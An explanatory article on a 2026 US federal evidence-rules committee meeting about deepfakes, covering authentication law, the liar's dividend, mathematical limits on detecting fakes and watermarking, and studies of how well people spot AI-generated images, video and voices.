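# OpenAI's October 2026 warning to US federal judges about deepfake evidence

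## What the judges heard in Boston and how US courts authenticate evidence

On 15 October 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules met in Boston to discuss deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos and audio recordings made with AI. The committee, made up of judges and lawyers, drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which control what a judge or jury in a US federal court may see and hear. It had invited speakers from OpenAI and Meta. Shira Anderson, OpenAI's policy counsel, said she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. Her claim was narrower than some headlines, which warned that deepfakes would be "impossible to verify". A court that cannot spot a fake by looking at it may still be able to find out where it came from, and US evidence law relies more on tracing the source of evidence than on inspecting it.

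The committee is part of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. In May 2026 it had nine members: five judges, two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a lawyer from the Department of Justice. Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, chairs it, and Judge Valerie Caproni is another member. The term of a third judge, Richard Sullivan, ended two weeks before the Boston meeting. Daniel Capra, a law professor, is the committee's Reporter and writes its drafts and background memoranda.

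None of them can change a rule alone. A proposal goes to the Standing Committee, a senior body, then out for public comment, then to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and finally Congress, which can stop it. Furman told the members in May that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. The committee's choices also matter outside the federal courts. State courts have their own versions of the authentication rule, usually worded very similarly, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*.

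The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI since 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) separates two problems. The first is whether a machine's output is reliable when everybody agrees that a machine produced it, as when a program compares two works of art for similarity. The second is that a party may offer a deepfake as a genuine recording. Maura Grossman and the retired judge Paul Grimm call these "acknowledged" and "unacknowledged" AI evidence, and *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) describes two rules that they urged the committee to consider. The committee has drafted two rules of its own but has adopted neither. Draft Rule 707 deals with acknowledged AI output, and Draft Rule 901(c) would set up a two-step procedure for claims that generative AI fabricated an item.

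At the May meeting, the members could not agree on whether deepfakes needed a rule. Capra argued that they did, partly because even the companies that build AI tools, he said, could not find a reliable way to identify what those tools fabricate. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the Department of Justice, replied that prosecutors and courts had handled edited photographs for years under the existing rules. She added that the race between programs that generate fakes and programs that detect them might look quite different in two years. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, described how another rules committee had called in specialists to test a working draft, and Furman proposed doing the same in the autumn.

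The committee had already held two symposia on AI, in Minneapolis and Washington, but members remembered those as general education, and the technology had since advanced. For Boston, it planned two more focused panels. AI experts would explain how the systems were developing and what terms a rule should use, and civil and criminal litigators would report whether they were encountering deepfakes in practice. This meant another year's delay. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the advisers had agreed to "dramatically delay action" while they organised the event.

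The public could attend the meeting in person or online, as PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) noted in June. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, was one of the interest groups that tried to shape the agenda. It wanted the panels to look beyond admission, and its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether an opposing party could properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to question about it. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes panellists in the Rule 707 session struggling to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software".

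The broadcaster N+ reported remarks on deepfakes by Anderson and Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, in Spanish; the quotations here are translated back into English. Anderson said that AI images keep improving and that she does "not think that in future there will be a scientific way to detect them." She also said that the tools different companies have built do not work together, and that no system will be "bulletproof". Norder said that media from the last few generations of leading models are "indistinguishable for human beings" from authentic content, and that the cost and time needed to make them are now negligible.

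The two statements are compatible, but Norder was describing what people can do today, while Anderson was making a forecast about science. Her forecast was specifically about images, though the news reports combined it with audio and video. She phrased it as her own expectation, and N+ mentions no supporting experiment or proof. The same report attributes a milder claim to the company representatives, that fake videos have become hard for both software and people to detect. A judge deciding whether to hear a forensic expert next month would want to know whether the OpenAI witness meant that fakes are hard to detect now or that they can never be detected.

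Furman was cautious. He said commentators keep predicting that courts will have to grapple with deepfakes, but "we have not yet seen many cases of this kind". In a survey by the judiciary's research arm, only 15 of 931 responding judges had faced a deepfake challenge. Furman had already encountered the technology himself. In June, he disclosed that an AI video on social media showed him as a maniacal Nazi who had jailed a private equity executive "for being a Republican" (Overley, 2026, *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*).

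Judge Caproni was probably the member who argued in May that Draft Rule 901(c) was premature and that the threat of prosecution already deters litigants from offering fakes. The minutes don't name members, but they refer to this one as "she", and Caproni and Shapiro were the only women among the members. Other speakers in Boston, from industry, universities and government, told the committee that the danger was real. Baker Botts thought the committee was split. By early November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

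### Detecting a fake and verifying a recording

Detection means judging from a file's content alone whether AI made or altered it. A viewer might try this by checking whether a speaker's lips match the words, and a program might search the pixels for statistical traces of a generator. Verification means establishing that a recording is what someone says it is, whether through witnesses, devices, records or any other means.

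Suppose a bystander films a fight outside a bar on her phone. Prosecutors charge a man with assault, and he says AI generated the clip. An analyst studies the pixels but can't tell whether the clip is real. The police have the phone, though, so an examiner can look for the original file and compare the time it was saved with the time of the first emergency call. The phone's location records may place it on that street, and clips saved just before and after may show the same people in the same clothes. The bystander can testify about what she saw and filmed, and a shop camera across the road may have recorded the same punch from another angle.

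None of this evidence depends on detection software, but it can be missing or misleading. The phone may be lost, or the clip may have reached the police as an anonymous upload with no device to examine. The bystander may be lying. Someone could play a deepfake on a good screen and film it, producing a genuine camera file of an event that never happened. Verification is laborious and sometimes impossible, but it fails case by case and for different reasons from detection. Better image generators can make detection less reliable without affecting the footage from a shop camera across the road.

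If Anderson's forecast about detection is right, the analyst in the example will always find nothing, and the examiner's work on the phone will matter more. Her remark that no system will be "bulletproof" can also apply to the tools companies use to mark or trace content. Such tools could still be useful in court, because courts do not require certainty about a recording, and evidence that is sometimes wrong can still change a judgement about what probably happened.

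Press coverage switched between detection and verification, often within a few lines. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) is about detection, but the article opens with verification, warning that deepfakes could make it harder for courts "to establish whether audio and video evidence is genuine". This weaker claim is fair, because losing one method makes verification harder. Evidence would be "impossible to verify" only if examining the file were the only way to learn about it.

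The committee had come close to this distinction five months earlier. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce initial evidence that an item was a deepfake, as Draft Rule 901(c) would require, if deepfakes were completely undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but suggested that other signs could serve as evidence, such as whether the item originated on a particular device or where it sat among other, genuine items. Both examples concern the file's history and would not require finding a flaw in the picture.

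### What the rules require

Before a jury sees a video, the party offering it (the proponent) must authenticate it by showing that it is what the proponent claims it is. The party objecting to it is the opponent. Rule 901(a) sets a low threshold, requiring only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is authentic. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find that the video is real. If so, the jury decides whether it is.

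The reason is Rule 104, which divides preliminary questions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege applies and whether evidence is admissible. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the judge must find the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. For instance, a statement offered to show what a man knew is relevant only if he heard it. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the court required only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find such facts. Authenticity falls under Rule 104(b) because a video offered as evidence of a fight outside the bar is relevant only if it really shows that fight.

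If a judge has heard both sides and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the bystander's clip is genuine, she must exclude it under the preponderance standard. But the sufficiency standard requires her to set aside her own doubts and find the clip authentic enough to go forward if a reasonable juror who believed the bystander could put the chance above 50 percent.

In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on amendments to both parts of Rule 104. One would add the preponderance standard to the text of Rule 104(a), which has never included it. The proposed sentence begins "Unless otherwise provided in these rules", and Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, so the amendment should not change the standard for authentication.

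Rule 901(b) lists ways of clearing that bar. It is a set of illustrations, and a proponent may use others. These are the ones that matter most for recordings:

- A witness with knowledge testifies that the item is what the proponent claims, as the bystander could do for her own clip.
- Somebody who has heard a person speak identifies the voice on a recording.
- The contents and other distinctive characteristics of the item, taken together with the circumstances, point to its origin.
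- Evidence describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. A shop can authenticate footage from an unattended security camera in this way.

Rule 901's list of examples has always included detection by ear and eye, since a witness who identifies a voice and a juror who weighs the look of a document are both judging content. An expert may also compare a disputed item with a genuine one. But the rule does not require the party offering the evidence to run a detection program or rule out AI in advance. Most of the examples rely on people and circumstances outside the file.

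Rule 902 makes some items self-authenticating, meaning they need no witness, on the theory that a seal, a signature or a certificate is assurance enough. Sealed public records, newspapers and certified business records qualify. Two later additions cover electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device. Certification of copied data usually relies on a hash value, a long number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the file on the device and the copy in court have the same hash value, the copy is exact.

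A matching hash shows that nobody altered the clip between the phone and the courtroom, but a deepfake stored on the phone from the start would also match. The opponent can still object, because under the committee's note to Rule 902(13), certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Someone could now fake older kinds of self-authenticating evidence too, and the draft note to Rule 901(c) identifies newspapers and other publications as the most obvious examples.

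### One phone video, from offer to jury

In the case of the fight outside the bar, the prosecutor gives the defence a copy of the clip before trial. If the defendant believes it is fake, his lawyer can file a motion *in limine*, a request for a ruling before the jury is in the room, or wait and object when the prosecutor offers the clip at trial. The Justice Department dislikes the second option. Shapiro told the committee that a late claim of fakery could force prosecutors to halt a trial while they looked for an expert.

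The prosecutor then lays a foundation, the lawyers' term for evidence that makes an exhibit admissible. In the simplest case, this takes about a minute. The bystander testifies that she was there, that she filmed the fight on her phone, and that the video fairly shows what she saw. If she has left the country, the prosecutor might call a friend of the victim who recognises the people on screen. Capra used almost exactly this example in May. He said that under current law, a witness who "recognizes" the people in the video is enough to get it to the jury, even when the opponent has made a credible charge of fakery. Such testimony is weak evidence that the video is real, because a man's friends would also recognise him in a good deepfake.

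The defence may cross-examine and present its own evidence, such as an analyst's testimony or a receipt that places the defendant across town. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could still find the clip authentic, not which side's evidence to believe. If a witness to the filming testifies, the judge will nearly always find that a juror could.

Besides being authenticated, the clip must be relevant, and any speech on it must satisfy the hearsay rule. The judge may still exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. *Deepfakes in Court*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum article, centres its proposal for national security cases on Rule 403. It recommends a hearing well before trial at which both sides argue about the disputed item. The judge would send the question of authenticity to the jury only after weighing under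 Rule 403 how the item might prejudice the party it is used against. Judges could adopt this procedure without a new rule. It is harder to predict how much evidence it would exclude, because Rule 403 favours admission and a video of the crime itself has great value as proof if it is real.

If the judge admits the clip, the defendant can repeat to the jury that it is fake, call his analyst and question the bystander's honesty. The jurors then decide whether they believe the video and how much it proves. Furman compared this with a confession that the defendant says the police forced out of him. The judge rules on whether the jury may hear the confession, and the defendant may still tell the jury that it was coerced.

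Norder's remark matters more here than Anderson's. Under the sufficiency standard, doubtful recordings go to the jury on the assumption that jurors can tell which are genuine, but according to Meta, human viewers can no longer tell the difference. In May, Furman agreed with Capra that testimony from somebody who recognises the faces in a video would not help a jury decide whether it was a deepfake. The jury would need better evidence about where the recording came from, and under the present rules it depends on the lawyers to find and present that evidence. A defendant who has no money for an analyst, or a plaintiff who represents herself, may not be able to do so.

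### The liar's dividend

A party can also dismiss a genuine recording as a possible deepfake. The advantage gained by doing so is called the liar's dividend. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), by Canadian lawyers at Blakes, also calls the tactic the "deepfake defence". It requires neither technical skill nor a fake recording. It works better as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warning people about them can make the tactic more effective.

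Under the sufficiency standard, a liar's bare claim that a clip is fake does not undo the bystander's testimony, and the judge still lets the jury see the clip. The claim can help the liar in other ways. Audrey Mitchell writes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that challenges to real evidence add the expense of validating it to litigation that is already long and expensive. Some jurors may also conclude that they cannot trust any video.

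Judges can already control that last kind of argument, and the draft note to Rule 901(c) gives two examples that didn't need a rule about AI. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of the demonstration under Rule 403 because he had not tried to connect it with the messages in his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the federal court in New York threw out the judgment his client had won.

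A lawyer who read the jury a headline about videos that are "impossible to verify" would be trying much the same thing as the defendant in *Peterson*. Anderson's own words would help him less than the headline. She said that science may never be able to detect a fake from the picture itself, and the prosecutor could respond by having the bystander testify and introducing her phone as evidence.

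## Mathematical limits on detecting fakes from the file alone

Several theorems bear on Anderson's forecast to the judges that science will never find a way to detect fakes. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, treated detecting a fake image as a statistical test and derived limits on its error rate. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) applied the same approach to writing. The easiest result to follow comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Their theorem limits how well any possible detector can perform, so it is the right kind of result for testing Anderson's forecast.

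### Measuring the distance between real and generated media

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Here, one list gives the probability of every image file that cameras might produce, and the other does the same for an image generator. TV is half the sum of the differences between each file's two probabilities, ignoring their signs. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no file appears on both. The proof relies on the fact that TV is also the largest gap, across all possible collections of files, between how often a generated file falls into the collection and how often a real one does.

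*Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case with two possible clips, one all black and one all white. People make the black clip three-quarters of the time and an AI model makes it one-quarter of the time, so the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI output is 0.5. The best possible detector labels every white clip AI-made and every black clip human-made. It catches three-quarters of the AI clips and wrongly flags a quarter of the human ones. More computing power would not help, because a clip contains nothing to examine except its color.

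Detectors usually give each file a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as fake. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate, the share of fakes caught, but also the false positive rate, the share of genuine files wrongly flagged. Plotting the first rate against the second for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

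### The ceiling on any detector

The proof by Sadasivan and colleagues takes three steps. At any threshold, the files that score above it form a collection, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by TV at most. The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. On the graph, then, the best conceivable curve starts at height TV on the left edge, climbs at 45 degrees and runs flat once it reaches 1. The only part of the unit square above this curve is a triangle in the top left corner. Two of its sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square gives the bound:

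AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the triangle has an area of 0.125 and the ceiling is 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the ceiling falls to 0.595, not much better than guessing. The same reasoning shows that there are limits on how many fakes a detector can catch at a fixed false positive rate, and on how often it can be right when half the files are fake.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught if 1% of genuine files are flagged | Most correct calls if half the files are fake |
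|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 50% |

The third column is probably the most relevant to a court, where a false positive could lead an expert to tell the jury that a genuine video is fake. Catching 90 percent of fakes while flagging only 1 percent of genuine files is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

In some cases, even the best possible detector cannot reach the ceiling. In the black and white example, TV is 0.5, which puts the ceiling at an AUROC of 0.875, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.75. The ideal detector would look up a file's probability on each list and choose the list where it is higher. Nobody has such lists for real photographs, so working software may fall well short of the theorem's limit.

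Other researchers objected that computers do not generate files truly at random. They start from a number called a seed, and a given model can produce only the files that its possible seeds lead to. A camera would almost never produce exactly one of those files, so TV is strictly speaking close to 1 and the bound no longer limits detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues accepted the point about TV but replied that no detector could exploit it in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. They proved a version of the bound for detectors with realistic computing power that differs negligibly from the original.

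### From text to pictures

The theorem was written for text, but it holds for any two distributions, including those of photographs, voice recordings and videos. The evidence that TV is small or shrinking does not transfer as easily. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better language models come closer to human writing, and supported this with two experiments. One used artificial text simple enough to calculate TV exactly. The other compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with text from the web, after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. Larger models came closer in both. But sorting words into groups can reduce TV but never increase it, so a small distance between the simplified texts does not show that the full texts were close.

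Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if a generator exactly reproduces the distribution of real images, no detector can do better than always guessing whichever is more common, real or fake. If real and fake images are equally common, any difference between their distributions lets some detector beat guessing. They also trained small generators on 19 sets of tiny images. Fakes were hardest to spot in the simplest sets, which the generators copied almost perfectly, and in the most varied sets, where mistakes were harder to notice. When the researchers raised the resolution of one set of medical images from 32 to 128 pixels a side, every detector became very accurate. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), however, higher resolution helped human viewers but not most of the automated detectors.

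The same bound also gives a minimum distance between the distributions for any given detector score. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) trained a detector to distinguish real photographs from the output of two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It reached an AUROC of 0.982 on unedited images, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.81. Those generators were therefore far from matching the photographs in the test, although some of the distance may reflect incidental differences between the two collections. Newer generators may be much closer.

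Theory gives some reason to expect image generators to keep closing the gap. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) proves that for diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, TV shrinks as training data grow. The proof assumes that the real distribution is smooth and that each part of the data interacts directly with only a few others. Photographs may not meet those conditions, and even if they do, a finite amount of training data need not bring TV to zero.

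The mathematics supports Anderson's forecast only if generated images become statistically identical to photographs, in which case no examination of pixels could tell them apart. The theorems do not show that this will happen, and Yao notes that the relevant distance for realistic images has not yet been estimated.

Yao's own theorem covers cases where somebody may edit a file before an expert sees it. The best separation that any image-only detector can guarantee equals the smallest total variation distance (TV) between the kind of image the editor wants to imitate and anything the editor can produce with the permitted changes. Editing can therefore make detection harder even if a generator's raw output is easy to recognise. Keeping the detector secret may slow an attacker down but cannot raise this limit. The theorem also applies to someone who edits a genuine photograph to look AI-made.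 Such an edit could help a litigant who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake. The limits can differ between the two directions, so a detector that resists one kind of deception may not resist the other.

Real recordings also vary. An old phone in a dark bar and a new one in daylight produce different files, and a detector tuned on one may raise false alarms on the other. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) similarly argues that a developer can sample as much AI text as needed, but human authors vary too much for one false positive rate to describe them all. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) describes a way to control false alarms in video detection by setting the threshold on a sample of real footage, but the false alarm rate drifts when the footage under test differs from that sample.

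### Many samples, many frames and one photograph

The month after Sadasivan and colleagues posted their paper, another University of Maryland group argued in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) that the earlier paper's pessimistic conclusion depended on judging one sample at a time. Their example was a social media account with many posts, all written by a person or all by a machine. Even if single posts are nearly indistinguishable, small differences add up. Unless the two original distributions are identical, the TV between collections of independent posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the value for single posts, so a TV of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 posts and a TV of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000.

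Suppose a detector is right 55 percent of the time on a single file, which is the best possible when TV is 0.1 and half the files are fake. If it errs equally often on real and fake files, a majority vote over 100 independent files from the same source would be right about 84 percent of the time, and a vote over 400 would be right about 98 percent of the time.

A 20-second phone video at 30 frames a second has 600 frames, but each is almost a copy of the one before, so the frames are far from independent. If all 600 were identical, they would give a detector no more information than one. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a second theorem for dependent samples, in which the number of samples required rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. They designed it for sentences grouped by topic, so it gives no usable figure for video.

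Movement between frames can also help a detector, because a generator has to reproduce it as well as each picture. The TV between whole clips is at least as large as the TV between single frames, since a detector can ignore all the frames but one. It may be much larger. *D3* (2025) reports that the video generators of the time failed to reproduce second-order features of real footage, which concern how the change from frame to frame itself changes. Later generators may have corrected this. A long video gives a detector more information than a photograph, but the advantage depends on what generators still get wrong about motion.

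The many-samples argument is little help with a single disputed photograph. An analyst could cut the picture into patches, but neighbouring patches share the same light, lens and subject, so they are not independent. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) has a theorem for detecting generated images from local differences, but its guarantee assumes independent samples. Sadasivan and colleagues had raised the same practical objection about text, where a teacher cannot ask a student to write several more essays to give the detector more data. A litigant might hand over 40 photographs from one phone, but pooling them would help only if all were real or all were fake, and would hide a single fake among 39 genuine ones.

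### Limits on watermarks

All this assumes that a generator's maker is trying to imitate real media as closely as possible. A maker can instead push the distributions apart by adding a watermark, a visible or hidden signal that software can recognise. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that TV can then be high and their ceiling close to 1. But it is difficult to keep the signal in place when someone tries to remove it.

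*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that "strong" watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality, and can make changes that often preserve it and together lead to a wide range of other good outputs. Such an attacker can remove the watermark even without the secret key used to detect it. The theorem does not rule out weaker watermarks that survive a specified set of ordinary changes, which the researchers thought could still be useful.

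In the theorem, an attack succeeds if it produces another output of equal quality, even if the content differs. That is enough for a student who wants any good essay, but someone forging evidence needs the picture to show a particular man throwing a particular punch, so they can change less of it.

The assumptions also held up poorly in one set of tests on text. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) found in *Sandcastles in the Storm* that altered texts stayed traceable to their originals after hundreds of edits and that automated judges of quality made frequent mistakes. Attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent once human reviewers had excluded damaged texts. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, so attacks may succeed more often in the future. The tests also don't show how image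 watermarks would perform.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) includes a proof that no image watermarking scheme can do all of the following: reliably recognise marked images, avoid flagging unmarked ones, remain undetectable without the key, and survive every change that preserves quality. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) set weaker requirements in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. They proved that a watermark could survive ordinary handling, resist forgery and be checkable by anyone, but they could not yet build it because existing image-recognition models are too easy to fool. They expected the result to extend to audio and video.

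### Evidence outside the file

The detector in these proofs receives only a file, but a court can also use evidence from witnesses and devices. In the theorem's terms, adding this evidence means comparing the distribution of genuine clips and their surrounding records with the distribution of fake clips and theirs. These distributions can be far apart even if the clips themselves are identical.

If real and fake clips of the fight outside the bar were indistinguishable, the total variation distance (TV) between them would be zero. In this example, which uses invented numbers, examiners still find an original file with matching time and location records for 90 percent of genuine clips but only 5 percent of fakes. An examiner who doubted every clip without a match would catch 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly doubt 10 percent of the genuine clips. The TV between real and fake clips, when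 each clip is considered together with its records, is therefore at least 0.85. A more realistic image generator would not change these figures, but a forger who learned to plant false records on phones could.

Signed files fall outside the bound for a different reason. As Fairoze and colleagues explain, the holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging the signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible, however convincing the picture is. Yao therefore excludes signatures and trusted metadata from the theorem about pixels. A valid signature ties a file to a key, but it doesn't prove that the event in the picture took place, since the phone that signed it may have been filming a screen.

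## Experiments with human viewers and detection software

Devin Norder of Meta told the judges in Boston that people cannot distinguish the output of recent leading models from authentic media. Researchers usually test this by showing volunteers a mix of real and generated files and asking which are which. If half the files are fake, someone who guesses will be right about 50 percent of the time.

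### What viewers and listeners can tell

The best summary of the older research is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, with 62.1 percent for audio, 57.3 for video, 53.2 for images and 52.0 for text. The margin of error around each figure includes 50 percent, hence the title, but that does not prove people were guessing. For audio, the margin ran from 38 to 83 percent because the researchers had only eight results to pool, so listeners may have been useless or fairly good.

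Several larger image studies have appeared since. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of play in an online quiz that Microsoft ran in August 2024. About 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements and got 62 percent right. Two-thirds of the images shown were AI-made, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored 67 percent. The fakes came from generators that are now old, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. Fewer than one in five got the three hardest images right, and all three were genuine photographs. The hardest showed US troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose blades looked still because of the fast shutter speed.

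The quiz also included real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object, a technique called inpainting. Players identified these correctly less than half the time. A forger would need only this kind of change to put a knife in a man's hand, and nearly all the pixels would still come from a real camera.

Viewers did better in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), correctly identifying 76 percent of AI images and 74 percent of photographs. More than 50,000 people took part, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent. Viewers do worse when the images are harder. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users averaged 54 percent on 120 deliberately difficult pictures, with fakes from Midjourney.

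*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reported a clearly contrary result. Its 1,664 participants averaged 85 percent accuracy in telling real portraits from fakes made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People judge faces better than other subjects, and two-thirds of the portraits were fake, which would again have favored anyone inclined to answer "AI". Even so, 85 percent is well above what participants would have scored by guessing or by always answering "AI".

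*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used the images closest to court exhibits. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators made counterparts from the descriptions. Each of 136 volunteers judged ten real and ten fake pictures. They were right 64.8 percent of the time, excluding the 5 percent of answers that were "unsure". They spotted 93 percent of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 51.0 percent from Flux-2-Max and 48.5 percent from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

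Tan and colleagues call the last two rates indistinguishable from chance, which is a little too pessimistic. The volunteers labelled 48.5 percent of the Gemini pictures fake, compared with 35.8 percent of the real photographs. If they had seen no difference, the two shares would have been about the same. They had some ability to tell the pictures apart, though far too little to settle a dispute.

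Viewers' mistakes varied by subject. They rejected 51.3 percent of real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. With damaged electronics, the more common mistake was accepting fakes as real, and viewers missed 43.1 percent of them. Accuracy was 72.0 percent for the fastest fifth of answers and 60.6 percent for the slowest, probably because people spent longer on the pictures they found hard to judge.

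Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 US adults in November 2025 for *Sure Enough to Share?*, a study of video. Each participant judged whether 18 clips of everyday scenes were human-made or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, and half were made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants got 62.5 percent right. On average they had predicted almost exactly that score, but they overrated their standing against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more inclined to call a clip human-made.

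Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people, who judged whether they were real or AI-generated with 60 percent accuracy overall. Viewers recognised 79 percent of AI clips that animated a still image but 43 percent of those that Veo 3 generated from a written description. There were only six Veo clips, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have lowered the figure. Viewers judged real footage of natural scenery correctly 48 percent of the time. Both video studies removed the sound, so viewers couldn't use clues such as a voice that doesn't match the lips.

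Voice clones raise a more specific worry for courts, because a witness can authenticate a recording by recognising the speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Three hundred listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Another 304 heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When the clips were a real voice and its clone, the typical listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. When they were two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent.

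So a sincere witness could easily attribute a cloned voice to the person it imitates. The listeners in the experiment did not know the speakers and heard clips averaging about five seconds. A wife or business partner listening to a ten-minute call might do better, and accuracy in spotting clones rose with the length of the clip. People rate some AI-generated faces as more human than real ones, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found no such effect for voice clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

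The table compares how often people flagged fakes with how often they flagged genuine files. Someone who guesses flags both at the same rate, so the gap between the two is zero, however suspicious or trusting they are.

| Study and material | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism*, images | 76% | 26% | 50 |
| Tan and colleagues, photographs, all six generators | 65% | 36% | 30 |
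| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Tan and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 49% | 36% | 13 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 clips only | 43% | 36% | 7 |

"Indistinguishable" is therefore slightly too strong, but it is nearly accurate for the best generators tested. Norder was also speaking in October 2026, about models newer than most of these. Based on these experiments, a judge has no reason to expect an ordinary viewer to recognize a good fake from the fake alone.

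### Training, warnings and jurors

Some kinds of help raise accuracy. In the pooled results that *As good as chance* reports, people with assistance averaged 65.1 percent, and this time the margin of error stayed above 50 percent. The assistance included training with feedback, advice from AI tools and "caricaturization", which exaggerates the flaws in a fake to make them visible. A juror would not normally have any of these. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes of studies up to December 2023, describes the results of such interventions as mixed.

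Practice alone seems to help little. Tan and colleagues found no real improvement between the first five pictures and the last five, and Pavão saw limited gains among people who repeated his test. Advice to look harder might even make people less accurate, because the volunteers who rejected real receipts had looked hard and mistaken ordinary flaws in the paper for signs of AI.

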